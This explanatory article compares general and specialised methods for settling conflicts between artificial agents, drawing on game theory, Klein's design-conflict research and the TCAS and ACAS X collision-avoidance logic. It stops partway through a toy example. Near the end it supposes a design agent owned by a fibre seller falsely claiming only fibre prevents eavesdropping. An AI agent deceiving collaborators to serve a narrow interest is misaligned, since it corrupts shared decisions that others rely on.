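# General and Case-Specific Methods for Resolving Conflicts Between Artificial Agents

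## What counts as a conflict between agents, and what makes a method general

Conflict resolution between artificial agents is the design of procedures for resolving situations in which agents get in each other's way. In this field, an agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include warehouse robots, the collision-avoidance computers in airliners, bidding programs and assistants built on large language models. Designers need these procedures when several agents share a building, an airspace, a market or a codebase.

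Engineers can resolve conflicts between artificial agents with a general method, which works on many kinds of conflict without being rebuilt for each, or with a set of specialised methods, each made for one kind of conflict and relying on facts that hold only there. They have tried both, with mixed results. Some of the disagreement about which is better comes from ambiguous terms, since "conflict" covers several quite different situations and a method can be general in one respect and narrow in another.

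### Plans, claims and interests

Agents are in conflict when their plans, claims or interests are incompatible as they stand. Conflicts between plans, between claims and between interests differ in what is needed to resolve them.

Two robots have incompatible plans if they approach a corridor from opposite ends and it has room for only one. Even if the same company owns both robots and doesn't care which goes first, one of them still has to wait or find another route.

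Two agents that keep records of the same stockroom might disagree about how many boxes of a part it holds, with one recording 40 and the other 14. These claims contradict each other, and bargaining is the wrong way to resolve them because splitting the difference gives 27, which is probably false. A recount, a timestamp, or knowing which agent has the better sensor would help.

Clashing interests are another kind of conflict. For example, two agents may each try to buy the only second-hand piano in a shop for different customers. Even if the agents agree on every fact about the piano, only one customer can have it.

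*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) similarly divides conflicts between self-driving cars into opposing actions, inconsistent beliefs and incompatible goals, a division borrowed from the peace researcher Johan Galtung. It defines two fully informed agents, A and B, as being in conflict when A would achieve its goals if B did what A asks, B would achieve its goals if A did what B asks, and no course of action achieves both sets of goals.

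Their running example has car A heading for an obstacle on a two-lane highway while car B comes up from behind in the left lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast. Its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that B is slow. A would like to pull out behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if B is slow, so with contradictory readings it has no plan that works in every situation it considers possible. The cars then go through up to four steps:

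1. They share observations. B reports its speed, and A trusts that report over its own sensors.
2. They share plans. If A worries that B might brake, B can tell A that it will not.
3. They share goals, and each may agree to adopt a goal of the other's.
4. They negotiate over which goals to give up. A function assigns a value to each combination of goals, and the cars follow the most valuable combination for which a joint plan exists.

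In the worked case, avoiding a collision has the highest priority, and B's goal of keeping its speed outranks A's goal of changing lanes immediately because B is in the fast lane. The order of the steps matters because each one requires the cars to give up more privacy or freedom than the one before. An apparent conflict of interests may also be a factual disagreement, in which case going straight to bargaining would make one car give something up unnecessarily. Damm and colleagues tried the analysis only on a small case study with two cars, treating everyone else on the road as part of the environment, so the scheme is more useful as a description of the problem than as proof of a solution.

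Some contradictions may be impossible to resolve automatically. *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments* (2014), a paper on "ambient intelligence" (rooms and buildings full of cooperating devices), singles out conflicts in the background knowledge an agent needs to do its job. The solution may be for the creator to redesign the agent's knowledge base.

### Some game theory

Clashing interests are hard to describe without a few mathematical terms. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. A *strategy* is an agent's way of choosing its moves. A set of strategies, one per agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

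The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how these can differ. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are from Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with the first agent's listed first.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives an agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does: 4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both agents with 1 when they could have had 3. It is also the only cell in the table that is not Pareto-optimal. The cells where only one agent defects are Pareto-optimal because any move away from "4, 0" lowers the first agent's payoff, and the same holds for the second agent in "0, 4". Pareto-optimality therefore rules out wasteful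 outcomes but still allows one agent to exploit the other.

A situation is *mixed-motive* when the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. A *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Baumann uses the term a little more widely and separates two reasons to defect. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss an agent avoids by not being the only one to cooperate. Both operate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3, so fear is the only reason to defect. The reason for defecting affects the choice of method. A fine on agents that exploit cooperators works against greed, but Stag Hunt players who defect out of fear need some reason to trust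 each other.

### A narrower definition of conflict

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is not Pareto-optimal. They note that this is broader than common usage because it includes overfishing as well as lawsuits and wars.

However, this definition excludes much of what the corridor, stockroom and piano examples cover. Two robots with the same goal that block each other in a corridor are not in a mixed-motive situation, and Hammond and colleagues class such failures as "miscoordination". Contradictory claims are not conflicts in themselves either, because a disagreement about a fact is not an outcome. It can lead to a bad one, which is why Hammond and colleagues treat unequal information as a risk factor. Clashing interests count only when the agents handle them wastefully. Selling the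 piano to either customer at a fixed price is Pareto-optimal, so no conflict has occurred, but there is a conflict if the agents argue until the shop closes and nobody gets the piano.

The reason for drawing the line there is that agents with identical preferences can coordinate easily if they can communicate. One announces what it will do, the others adapt, and none has a motive to lie. Agents with different interests may have such a motive. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, while greater capability could make conflict worse. But the wider definition is more useful for judging methods, because someone running a warehouse needs the robots to get through the corridor whether or not their interests differ.

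### Three ways of being general

A method can be general across *kinds of conflict*, handling the corridor, the stockroom and the piano alike. The four steps for cars come fairly close, since they deal in turn with beliefs, plans and goals. But they do so for road traffic, and the function that ranks the goals has to contain the values and laws of the road. Such facts, which a general method needs before it can run in a particular application, make up its *case description*.

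Generality across *applications* is a separate property. Generalized Partial Global Planning (GPGP), a framework from the University of Massachusetts, helps small groups of agents coordinate their schedules. *Evolution of the GPGP Domain-Independent Coordination Framework* (Lesser, Decker and colleagues, 1998) describes its use in assessing situations from distributed data, gathering information, coordinating engineering work and scheduling in hospitals. This is a wide range for a method that addresses a fairly narrow kind of problem, coordinating tasks that depend on one another. Over three years of such use, the team extended both the framework and its language for describing agents' tasks, which suggests that "without a rebuild" is a matter of degree.

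A method can also be general across *counterparts*, meaning that it still works when the other agent comes from a different designer and follows different habits. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. A separate model described each road scene to them. Without the specialised training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations; the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each had learned a workable rule, but the two rules were incompatible. The experiment was set up to produce a mismatch, so it doesn't measure how often specialised agents clash in practice, but it does show that agents trained to follow sound local rules can fail badly when paired with an agent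 trained on different ones.

Even a general method has limits. Baumann points out that what a learning method can achieve depends on the opponent, and that no method will bring about mutual cooperation with an agent that always defects. Researchers can still measure how well a method works with unfamiliar agents by testing it in held-out scenarios, which its designers did not see while building it.

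A method can be general in one of these ways without being general in the others. The rule "give way to traffic from the right" settles one kind of conflict in one application, but it works between complete strangers as long as they know the rule. Many sophisticated negotiating programs do not work between strangers.

### Where the generality sits

It also helps to ask which part of a system is supposed to be general. One such part is the protocol, the set of rules for an interaction, such as who may make which offer and when. *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues, 1999) describes a protocol for agents that compete for resources or depend on each other's tasks. The agents exchange a fixed set of messages, including request, propose, accept, decline, counter-propose and decommit. They agree on commitments to do a task, finish it by a deadline, not start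 it before a certain time, or leave it alone for a while. For example, suppose one agent needs a result by noon and is holding a machine that the other agent needs all morning. The first promises to stay off the machine, and the second promises the result by noon.

Nothing in that exchange depends on what the machine is or what the result is for, but the strategy for conducting it does. Wagner and colleagues hold that the protocol can be independent of the domain, but that agents still need domain-specific strategies to negotiate effectively. Which agent should compromise, and how an agent recognises a stalemate, depend on how much each task is worth and how much harm a delay would do. A designer who claims to have built a general negotiation system may therefore have built only a general set of messages, and left the harder work of designing strategies to whoever installs it.

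The general part of a method can also be its *resolving algorithm*, the procedure that takes in the competing plans, claims or preferences and computes an answer. A central planner that knew every agent's abilities, constraints and goals could search for a set of commitments that prevents the conflict, but Wagner and colleagues consider such central control undesirable in many systems and perhaps impossible in some. Another option is an arbitrator, a third party whose decision the agents must accept (a mediator can only help them towards one). Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems*, review seven families of technique for contradictory knowledge, from Bayesian networks, which update beliefs by the rules of probability, to genetic algorithms, which combine and filter candidate solutions.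 They conclude that the right choice depends on the domain: how many agents there are, whether they are self-interested, what sort of agreement they need and how much they know about each other. That is plausible, but the review compares the techniques by their properties and does not test them against each other.

If the right method depends on the case, a system can carry several methods, called a *portfolio*, and use a procedure called a *selector* to choose among them. For instance, fixed social laws may suit a stable setting, and one-off contracts a fast-changing one. GPGP began as a portfolio. *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (Decker and Lesser, 1995) starts from the finding that no single coordination mechanism is best in all environments, and offers a family of mechanisms, each a response to particular features of the agents' tasks. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Coordination*,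 the agents, rather than the designer, choose a mechanism while running by assessing the likely benefit of each.

Computer scientists call the wider problem algorithm selection, which Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015) describe as choosing an algorithm for each individual problem to exploit differences in how algorithms perform. It has been tested in practice on problems such as planning routes for fleets of robots. A portfolio blurs the distinction between general and case-specific methods, because the system as a whole can be general even if every method in it is specialised, provided that the selector can distinguish between the conflicts.

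### The case for general methods

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the most ambitious argument for generality. It argues that cooperation problems share a structure at every scale, so AI research should treat cooperation as one field with a unified theory and vocabulary. The structure consists of four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms, markets or legal systems.

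Dafoe and colleagues take their examples from driving and pandemic preparation. A self-driving car has to work out whether a pedestrian with a phone has noticed it, warn the cars behind of debris, and convince another driver that it will cross a lane without stopping in it. A city might add an institution such as congestion charges. Governments preparing for a pandemic have to understand each other's interests well enough to divide the costs, report outbreaks honestly, keep their promises to share supplies during a crisis, and set up international bodies that others regard as legitimate. Dafoe and colleagues also argue that humans historically moved from a narrow cooperative intelligence, which solved a limited class of problems and failed when conditions changed, to an increasingly general one.

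Dafoe and colleagues also note that if two agents have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the agents have some interest in common. Skill at finding joint gains should therefore be useful in nearly every setting. This count treats all games as equally likely, which they are not in the real world, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that purely opposed interests are rare there too.

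The argument for general methods is weakest where it assumes that problems with the same description have the same solution. A car that promises to clear a lane and a state that promises to export vaccines both face a commitment problem, but the same device may not hold both to their word. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this and call the field a bet on which conversations will be productive. They also warn that agents can use skill in cooperating to exclude or coerce outsiders.

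There are also more practical arguments for general methods. A team that builds one method designs, tests and reviews it for security once, and a fix to it benefits every application. Ten specialised methods need ten sets of maintainers who remember why each rule is there. The most serious argument concerns conflicts that nobody foresaw. Specialised methods exist only where someone expected trouble, so for a new kind of dispute there is either no method or one whose assumptions no longer hold.

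### The case for specialised methods

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from research on people by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. She studied fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources, where whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. Economists had tended to recommend either government control or private ownership for these social dilemmas. According to Baumann's summary, neither succeeded uniformly, and the most durable arrangements came from the users themselves and fitted local conditions.

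Ostrom hoped to find particular rules that went with success, so she and her colleagues coded the rules in dozens of case studies. They found 112 different rules just on matters such as where, when and how people could harvest, and the rules associated with success varied so much from site to site that she gave up the search. The features that recurred among the long-lived systems were more abstract: clear boundaries around who may use the resource, monitoring, penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences, and cheap local ways to settle disputes.

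Ostrom's work therefore supports general principles, with rules that are set locally, and gives less support to the hope of a single finished method. It is uncertain how far this applies to software, because Ostrom's fishers and farmers could watch each other, talk and rewrite their own rules, and many artificial agents can do none of these things.

The engineering value of local knowledge is easier to specify. If every robot follows the rule that the one on the right goes first, two robots can pass a junction without exchanging messages. A general negotiator would have to open a conversation, describe the junction, and weigh proposals, and Wagner and colleagues note that agents under time pressure may have to abandon negotiation because it takes too long. A specialised method can also exploit limits that hold only in its own domain, such as how fast an aircraft can climb, and engineers can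 test it far more thoroughly because they know which situations it will face.

### What a selector is worth: an invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the conflicts in a system are of type A. A general method settles 80% of conflicts, whatever their type. A specialized method settles 95% of type A conflicts but only 40% of the rest.

Used alone, the specialist settles 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 73% of all conflicts. It does much better than the general method on type A, the most common problem, but settles fewer conflicts overall. At these success rates, type A would have to make up about 73% of conflicts for the specialist alone to match the general method.

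A perfect selector sends type A conflicts to the specialist and all others to the general method. Together, the two methods settle 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89% of conflicts, nine percentage points more than the general method alone.

A real selector misidentifies some share *e* of the conflicts of each type. Sending a type A conflict to the general method lowers its success rate by 15 points, from 95% to 80%. These conflicts are 60% of the total, so such errors lower the overall rate by 9*e* points. Sending any other conflict to the specialist lowers its success rate by 40 points, from 80% to 40%. These are 40% of the total, so such errors lower the overall rate by 16*e* points. The overall success rate is therefore 89 − 25*e* percent, and the selector's nine-point advantage over the general method alone disappears when *e* reaches 9/25, or 36%. A selector that chose at random would settle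 76.5% of conflicts, fewer than the 80% that the general method settles alone.

Sending the specialist other conflicts lowers the share settled more than missing type A conflicts does, which is an argument for a cautious selector. A selector that misses half of the type A conflicts but sends the specialist nothing else still settles 84.5%, compared with 81% for one that catches every type A conflict but also sends the specialist half of the others.

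The results are more troubling when the mix of conflicts changes after the system is in use. The table shows the same calculation with type A reduced to 20% of conflicts and all success rates unchanged.

| | Type A is 60% of conflicts | Type A is 20% of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| General method alone | 80% | 80% |
| Specialist alone | 73% | 51% |
| Perfect selector with both | 89% | 83% |
| Error rate at which the selector stops helping | 36% | about 9% |

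A selector that is wrong one time in five is well worth using in the first column, where it brings the total to 84%. In the second column, it lowers the total to 76%, which is less than the general method achieves without a selector, even though neither method performs any worse.

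## Design disputes: separating general advice from engineering knowledge

Around 1990, researchers working on cooperating expert systems made an early and detailed case for general conflict resolution between artificial agents. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The researchers wanted several such programs to design a product together, with one responsible for strength, for example, another for cost and another for ease of manufacture. These agents share the goal of a good product but disagree about its design. One may choose a shape for its strength while another objects that it would be hard to manufacture.

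Human engineers have the same disputes, at great expense. Klein (1999), in *Towards a Systematic Repository of Knowledge About Managing Collaborative Design Conflicts*, describes the design of Boeing's 767-F aircraft by hundreds of teams, who often discovered conflicts only days or months after they arose. Rework rates of 25–30% were typical, and some chains of conflict took up to 15 rounds of changes to settle.

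Mark Klein had by then worked on the problem for about a decade. His doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Conflict resolution in cooperative design* (Klein, 1990), covers disputes between machine agents about the design itself during routine design. He based its model on how human experts design together.

### Klein's argument

At the time, some developers removed conflicts in advance by discussing every disagreement that might arise between the expert systems and changing the rules until none remained. Polat, Shekhar and Guvenir (1993), in *Distributed conflict resolution among cooperating expert systems*, say this is effective but takes a great deal of effort when the agents' knowledge is large and varied. Other developers let conflicts occur and gave the program a simple remedy, such as undoing an earlier decision or relaxing the constraint with the lowest numerical weight.

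Klein proposed that expertise in resolving conflicts is separate from expertise in the subject of the dispute. For instance, someone who has settled many disagreements has learned to look for another way of reaching the same goal. This works for both solar houses and computer networks, the two kinds of design that Klein studied.

Victor (1993), in *Negotiation Between Distributed Agents in a Concurrent Engineering System*, explains that the proposal draws on an analogy with expert systems. Early expert systems mixed facts about their subject with instructions about what to do next, which made them hard for specialists to understand or modify. Later systems kept the two apart and became more flexible. Klein expected the same benefit from taking conflict resolution out of the engineering rules. A cabling specialist could then write down what she knew about cables without anticipating every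 objection from the cost specialist.

The argument contains two claims, that developers can store conflict-resolution knowledge separately from engineering knowledge and that conflict-resolution knowledge applies in many domains. The first can be true without the second. Developers could store a rule such as "move the computer nearer to the socket" in a separate file, but it would still be useless outside office design.

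### From a clash to a proposal

Klein's test system designed local area networks, which connect the computers in a building or site. Its six agents covered the available technology, security, reliability, vendors' needs, expandability and economics. They posted descriptions of components on a "blackboard", a data store that all of them could read, and refined or criticised each other's entries. Each agent also had the same conflict-resolution component, and the first agent to detect a conflict took the lead in resolving it.

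One of Klein's strategies, "backtrack to untried plan for goal", shows how the component worked. Klein and Dellarocas use it in *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems* to explain how general advice becomes specific. This section applies it to an invented dispute about a cable.

The security agent specifies optical fibre for the main cable because fibre is hard to tap. The economics agent sets a maximum price that only copper cable meets. A checking procedure looks for constraints on the same feature of a component that no single value can satisfy. It reports a conflict here because no available cable is both fibre and cheap enough. This check doesn't require knowledge of eavesdropping or budgets, because it only tests whether the two sets of permitted cables overlap.

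The component then places the conflict in a taxonomy, a tree of conflict classes that runs from broad to narrow. Klein's taxonomy had 115 classes. To find the right one, the component asks the design agents questions in an abstract vocabulary of goals, plans, constraints and resources. If the answers show that the security agent chose fibre as one of several ways to reach a goal, the advice for that class of conflict is to try another way to reach that goal.

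This advice is a template with blanks for the goal and the plan. The component asks the security agent what the fibre was for and what else would serve the same purpose. The agent replies that the goal was to prevent eavesdropping and that encrypting the traffic would also achieve it. Filling in the blanks yields a concrete proposal to lay copper cable and encrypt the traffic. Asking the economics agent the same questions might produce a rival proposal, such as keeping the fibre and buying cheaper servers.

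The component ranks the proposals using rules of thumb that have nothing to do with networks, such as choosing the most specific plan or the one that changes the design least. The design agents make the final decision because only they can judge the resulting network. If they accept encryption, the component sends the change as an instruction to the security agent, which alters the design. If the encryption equipment exceeds the budget, the component handles the new conflict the same way.

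If the advice for the narrowest matching class fails, or the taxonomy has no narrow class for the dispute, the component moves up to a broader class and tries its advice. Klein expected narrow advice to apply to fewer conflicts but usually to be more efficient. The taxonomy is therefore a selector with a general method to fall back on. A wrong choice wastes some time, but the conflict can still be settled at the next level up. This safeguard depends on the agents noticing that the advice has failed. If the advice produces a mediocre network and no agent objects, the component stops searching.

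### From design software to a reference work

In the 1990s, Klein's paper *Conflict management as part of an integrated exception handling approach* widened the subject by treating design conflicts as one type of "exception", a category that also includes execution errors and missed opportunities. Klein and Dellarocas then proposed a shared service that would handle exceptions for a whole system of agents. One of their examples is a deadlock in which each agent is waiting for another's output. No single agent can detect the circle, but the service can do so by asking each agent which other agent's output it needs. It can then break the circle by replacing one agent with another that needs different inputs. By the time of this proposal, the team had collected about 100 diagnoses and 300 strategies.

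In 1999, Klein turned the idea into a reference work for people. He built this repository on the Process Handbook, an MIT database of more than 5,000 descriptions of how organisations do things. The repository links each kind of design process to the conflicts that typically arise in it, and each kind of conflict to suitable ways of handling it. It had about 200 of these, drawn from some 50 publications in fields including artificial intelligence, sociology and industrial engineering.

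Klein's earlier model applied only once a conflict existed, but the repository also covers how to anticipate, avoid and detect one. Designers can avoid arguments over terminology by agreeing on terms before they start, and they can anticipate a shortage by watching for changes that use more of a scarce resource. A separate part of the repository covers managing the whole effort: which conflicts to look for, when to look, who picks the remedy and what to record for next time.

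The best argument for keeping the repository general is that designers can use it to borrow ideas from other industries. A car designer who looks up "geometric overlap", where two parts occupy the same space, finds that the aircraft industry assembles a digital model first and that the software industry builds a trial version every day. An aircraft designer looking for ways to avoid conflicts finds a technique from car makers. But a person still has to adapt each idea to the case, for example by working out what a daily trial version of a car would be. The 1991 model handled this step by questioning agents.

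### Other ways to organise the knowledge

Klein's model selects advice according to the class of conflict. The Cooperating Experts Framework, developed by Susan Lander and Victor Lesser, gave more weight to circumstances. According to Lesser, its strategies included compromise, generating random alternatives, generating alternatives within constraints, retrieving values from similar past cases, and revising and merging the agents' goals. The choice among them could depend on how severe the conflict was, how flexible the agents were, how much effort they had already spent, and how much computation a new solution would need. The same conflict might therefore lead to a wider search early in a project and a quick compromise later.

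Lander and Lesser tried the framework in STEAMER, a system for designing steam condensers. The pump and motor agents had to agree on power, and the pump and heat-exchanger agents on water flow. Each agent began with a proposal that suited itself, because it would have less freedom to do so later. The others rated the proposal on a scale from infeasible to excellent. A design might pass if, for instance, every agent rated it at least "fair" and the average was at least "good".

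The framework supplied the same mechanisms for recording conflicts and exchanging messages in every domain, while STEAMER contained the descriptions of motors and pumps. When Victor wrote, Lander was still investigating the strategies and the rules for choosing between them.

Even a narrow field can leave room for several methods. Khalil and colleagues report that Adler and colleagues (1989) experimented with eight conflict-resolution strategies in network management. As Polat and colleagues describe that work, similar agents each controlled telephone traffic in their own region, and the main problem was excessive demand in some parts of the network. These agents had much more in common than a security expert and an accountant do, and their disputes were all about capacity, but they could still either merge their plans after a conflict or develop a shared plan from the top down to avoid one.

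Polat and Guvenir of Bilkent University and Shekhar of the University of Minnesota rejected shared strategies. In their model, each agent keeps its own conflict-resolution knowledge, which the others can't see, and picks a strategy according to its own interests. It can switch strategies after watching what the others do.

Their example is the layout of an office:

1. An agent responsible for functionality puts a desk and a separate computer desk near the window, for the view and the sunlight. The client's agent objects that the occupant will have to walk too much between them. It applies a specific rule, to keep frequently used objects close together, while the functionality agent applies a general one, to try other locations. They agree to put the desks side by side, with the computer desk still near the window.
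2. The cost agent objects to having two chairs so close together. The agents remove one and rotate the computer desk so that the remaining chair serves both.
3. The electricity agent proposes an extension cord for the computer, and the cost agent refuses to pay for it. The electricity agent's specific rule is to keep electrical devices near sockets. The functionality agent has only its general rule, and gives up its preference for sunlight. The computer desk moves next to the socket.

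In the disputes over walking and the extension cord, the general rule made an agent willing to consider other layouts, and a specific rule indicated which layout to consider. Under the model, agents should try specific strategies first, because general ones take more computation and may lead to poor solutions.

Polat and colleagues' main argument for private knowledge is that a shared body of advice has to be rebuilt whenever an agent joins, leaves or changes. This objection is stronger against specific advice than against general advice. A rule about sockets may need revision when a new kind of electrical device arrives, but "try another plan for the same goal" doesn't refer to any particular agent. *A Negotiation Platform for Cooperating Multi-Agent Systems* (Polat, 1993) adds that a mediator would not know enough about the problem to decide well outside its own expertise. Klein's model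 partly meets this objection by leaving the final choice to the design agents. Private strategies, however, don't guarantee agreement. The agents can run out of acceptable proposals and end with a design that doesn't satisfy the client.

*Coping with conflict in cooperative knowledge-based systems* (1997) describes a later system that took a middle course. It uses four general methods: inquiry, arbitration, persuasion and accommodation. If one fails, the system tries the next, and only the order is specialised to the application. The paper illustrates the methods with a prototype for designing buildings.

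### How well the claim held up

Klein's network design system showed that general advice can be written precisely enough for a program to turn it into specific design changes. It did not show that this approach produced better designs than hand-built rules would have, or produced them with less work.

Klein and Dellarocas considered the approach "substantially validated" by nearly a decade of systems for design and requirements gathering, but they had not yet run their planned controlled experiments. These would measure solution time, resource use and whether agents could work in several settings without modification, first in a simulation and then in a system that its builders had not designed for the service. The second stage would have been a good test of generality. Klein was more cautious about the repository in 1999, when it had received only limited internal evaluation, and called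 firm conclusions about its usefulness premature. Participants in a project to redesign a financial firm's hiring thought the Process Handbook's method had given them a wider range of ideas, but this was evidence about redesigning processes, not resolving conflicts.

Nobody appears to have tested general advice and hand-built rules on the same conflicts. Klein and the Bilkent group nevertheless agreed that specific advice usually works better where it applies. The case for general advice therefore rested on unforeseen conflicts, and none of these projects seems to have measured how common those were.

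The general method also required agents to answer questions about a conflict and carry out the resulting instructions. In the cable dispute, the security agent supplied the idea of encryption. If it had stored only the rule "use fibre", the advice to try another plan would have produced nothing. Klein and Dellarocas's language for these exchanges had about 100 types of question and 10 types of action. An agent didn't need to handle all of them, but the more sophisticated strategies, which Klein and Dellarocas presumed to be more effective, needed the more advanced ones. Agents built on language models can now read a dispute in ordinary language, which may make these requirements easier to meet.

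A rough calculation shows when the general method saves work. If developers would otherwise write one set of conflict rules for every pair of *n* agents, they would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 sets, or 15 for six agents. The general method needs only *n* interfaces, one per agent. If an interface takes *k* times as much work as a set of rules, the general method takes less work when *k* is less than (*n* − 1)/2, which is 2.5 for six agents and 9.5 for twenty. The calculation leaves out the work of compiling the general advice, which several projects could share, and assumes that every pair of agents needs rules, which is often untrue.

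Other researchers hoped to share that effort. In *Hierarchical Conflict Management*, Goldstein (1994) planned a rule base that would build on Klein's work by matching a domain's concepts to general techniques. The library for generating alternative plans did not yet exist.

Klein's model also assumes that the agents want the best overall design and will sacrifice some of their own preferences for it. If the security agent belonged to a company that sold fibre, it might falsely answer that only fibre would prevent eavesdropping, and the component could not tell that the answer was false. Separate research on negotiation protocols dealt with such self-interested agents.

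## Aircraft collision avoidance: from hand-written rules to computed logic

Aviation engineers have made the kind of direct comparison that is missing for design disputes. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance computer that runs on hand-written rules. Its intended replacement gets its logic from a general mathematical method, and the replacement's developers have tested both systems in the same simulated encounters.

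Two aircraft have conflicting plans when their courses would bring them to the same place at the same time. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and the onboard computer is a backup if that fails. Unlike software that plans collision-free routes in advance, it has only seconds to find a solution.

### How TCAS works

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, work began in the US on an onboard collision avoidance system. That work eventually produced the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS works. All three authors worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop both TCAS and its successor.

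TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude. If the aircraft might become a threat, pilots hear "Traffic, Traffic" and look for it. This warning is a *traffic advisory*. If they need to manoeuvre, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Resolution advisories deal only with climbing and descending, never with turning. TCAS chooses one in three steps:

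1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for example, have 24 seconds. If both the time and the distance are small, an advisory is necessary.
2. It simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. It picks the direction that leaves more separation.
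3. It tries several vertical speeds in that direction and picks the lowest that leaves enough separation.

The two aircraft may have different sensor readings, so both computers could choose to climb. To prevent this, a TCAS unit that issues an advisory also sends the other aircraft a message not to climb or not to descend. If both units choose incompatible directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse its advisory. This tie-break is arbitrary but quick, like the right-of-way rule for robots at a junction.

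TCAS depends on pilots following its advisories. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the second crew to climb instead, but its rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle that specific situation.

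### Decades of accumulated rules

The full logic is more complex than these three steps. It has many other rules and settings that compensate for sensor errors and variation in how pilots respond, govern when an advisory should change, and handle several threats at once. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that engineers had tuned many of the settings to varying extents, and that the logic included rules "whose justification has been lost". When engineers tried to correct one part of the logic, they unexpectedly affected other parts. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

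Even when the reason for a rule is known, the rule can stay in place after that reason no longer applies. TCAS issues no resolution advisories to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explains that this cutoff was introduced because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off used to trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody has adjusted the cutoff.

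The rules are also poorly suited to the way aircraft now fly. In the United States, an aircraft flying on instruments may legally pass 500 feet above or below one flying by sight. TCAS often treats this as a threat, and such encounters account for 51% of the resolution advisories recorded in the country. Planned reductions in the spacing between aircraft would make the problem worse.

### Computing the advice instead

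The 2010 report proposed that engineers describe how aircraft, pilots and sensors behave and let a computer work out the best advice. This became the basis of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), on which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research in 2009. ACAS X treats an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. The model has four parts:

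- *States* describe the situation at one moment. In ACAS X they include the positions and velocities of the aircraft, and an adequate model may need as many as 10 million of them.
- *Actions* are the available choices, which here are the various resolution advisories and staying silent.
- *Transition probabilities*, written P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They reflect the fact that some pilots respond later than others.
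- *Costs*, written C(*s*, *a*), measure how undesirable the results are. A near mid-air collision, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a very large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. If V(*s*) is the lowest expected total cost from state *s* onwards, then

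V(*s*) = the minimum over *a* of [C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The best action is the one that gives this minimum.

*Dynamic programming* solves the equation by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet, at which the cost of each state is known. The computer uses those costs to find the best action one step earlier, then repeats this for each earlier step. The method never has to list the possible flight paths, which outnumber the particles in the universe. In 2012, the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates once a second how likely each state is and uses the table to look up which advisory to give.

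The method contains nothing about aviation, and people have applied it to problems from robot control to medical diagnosis. All the facts about aircraft are in the case description, which consists of the probabilities and the costs.

### A toy encounter

A small invented example shows the calculation. Two aircraft will pass each other in two time steps, and altitude is measured in whole levels. If they are at the same level when they pass, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. Each time step with an advisory carries a penalty of 20.

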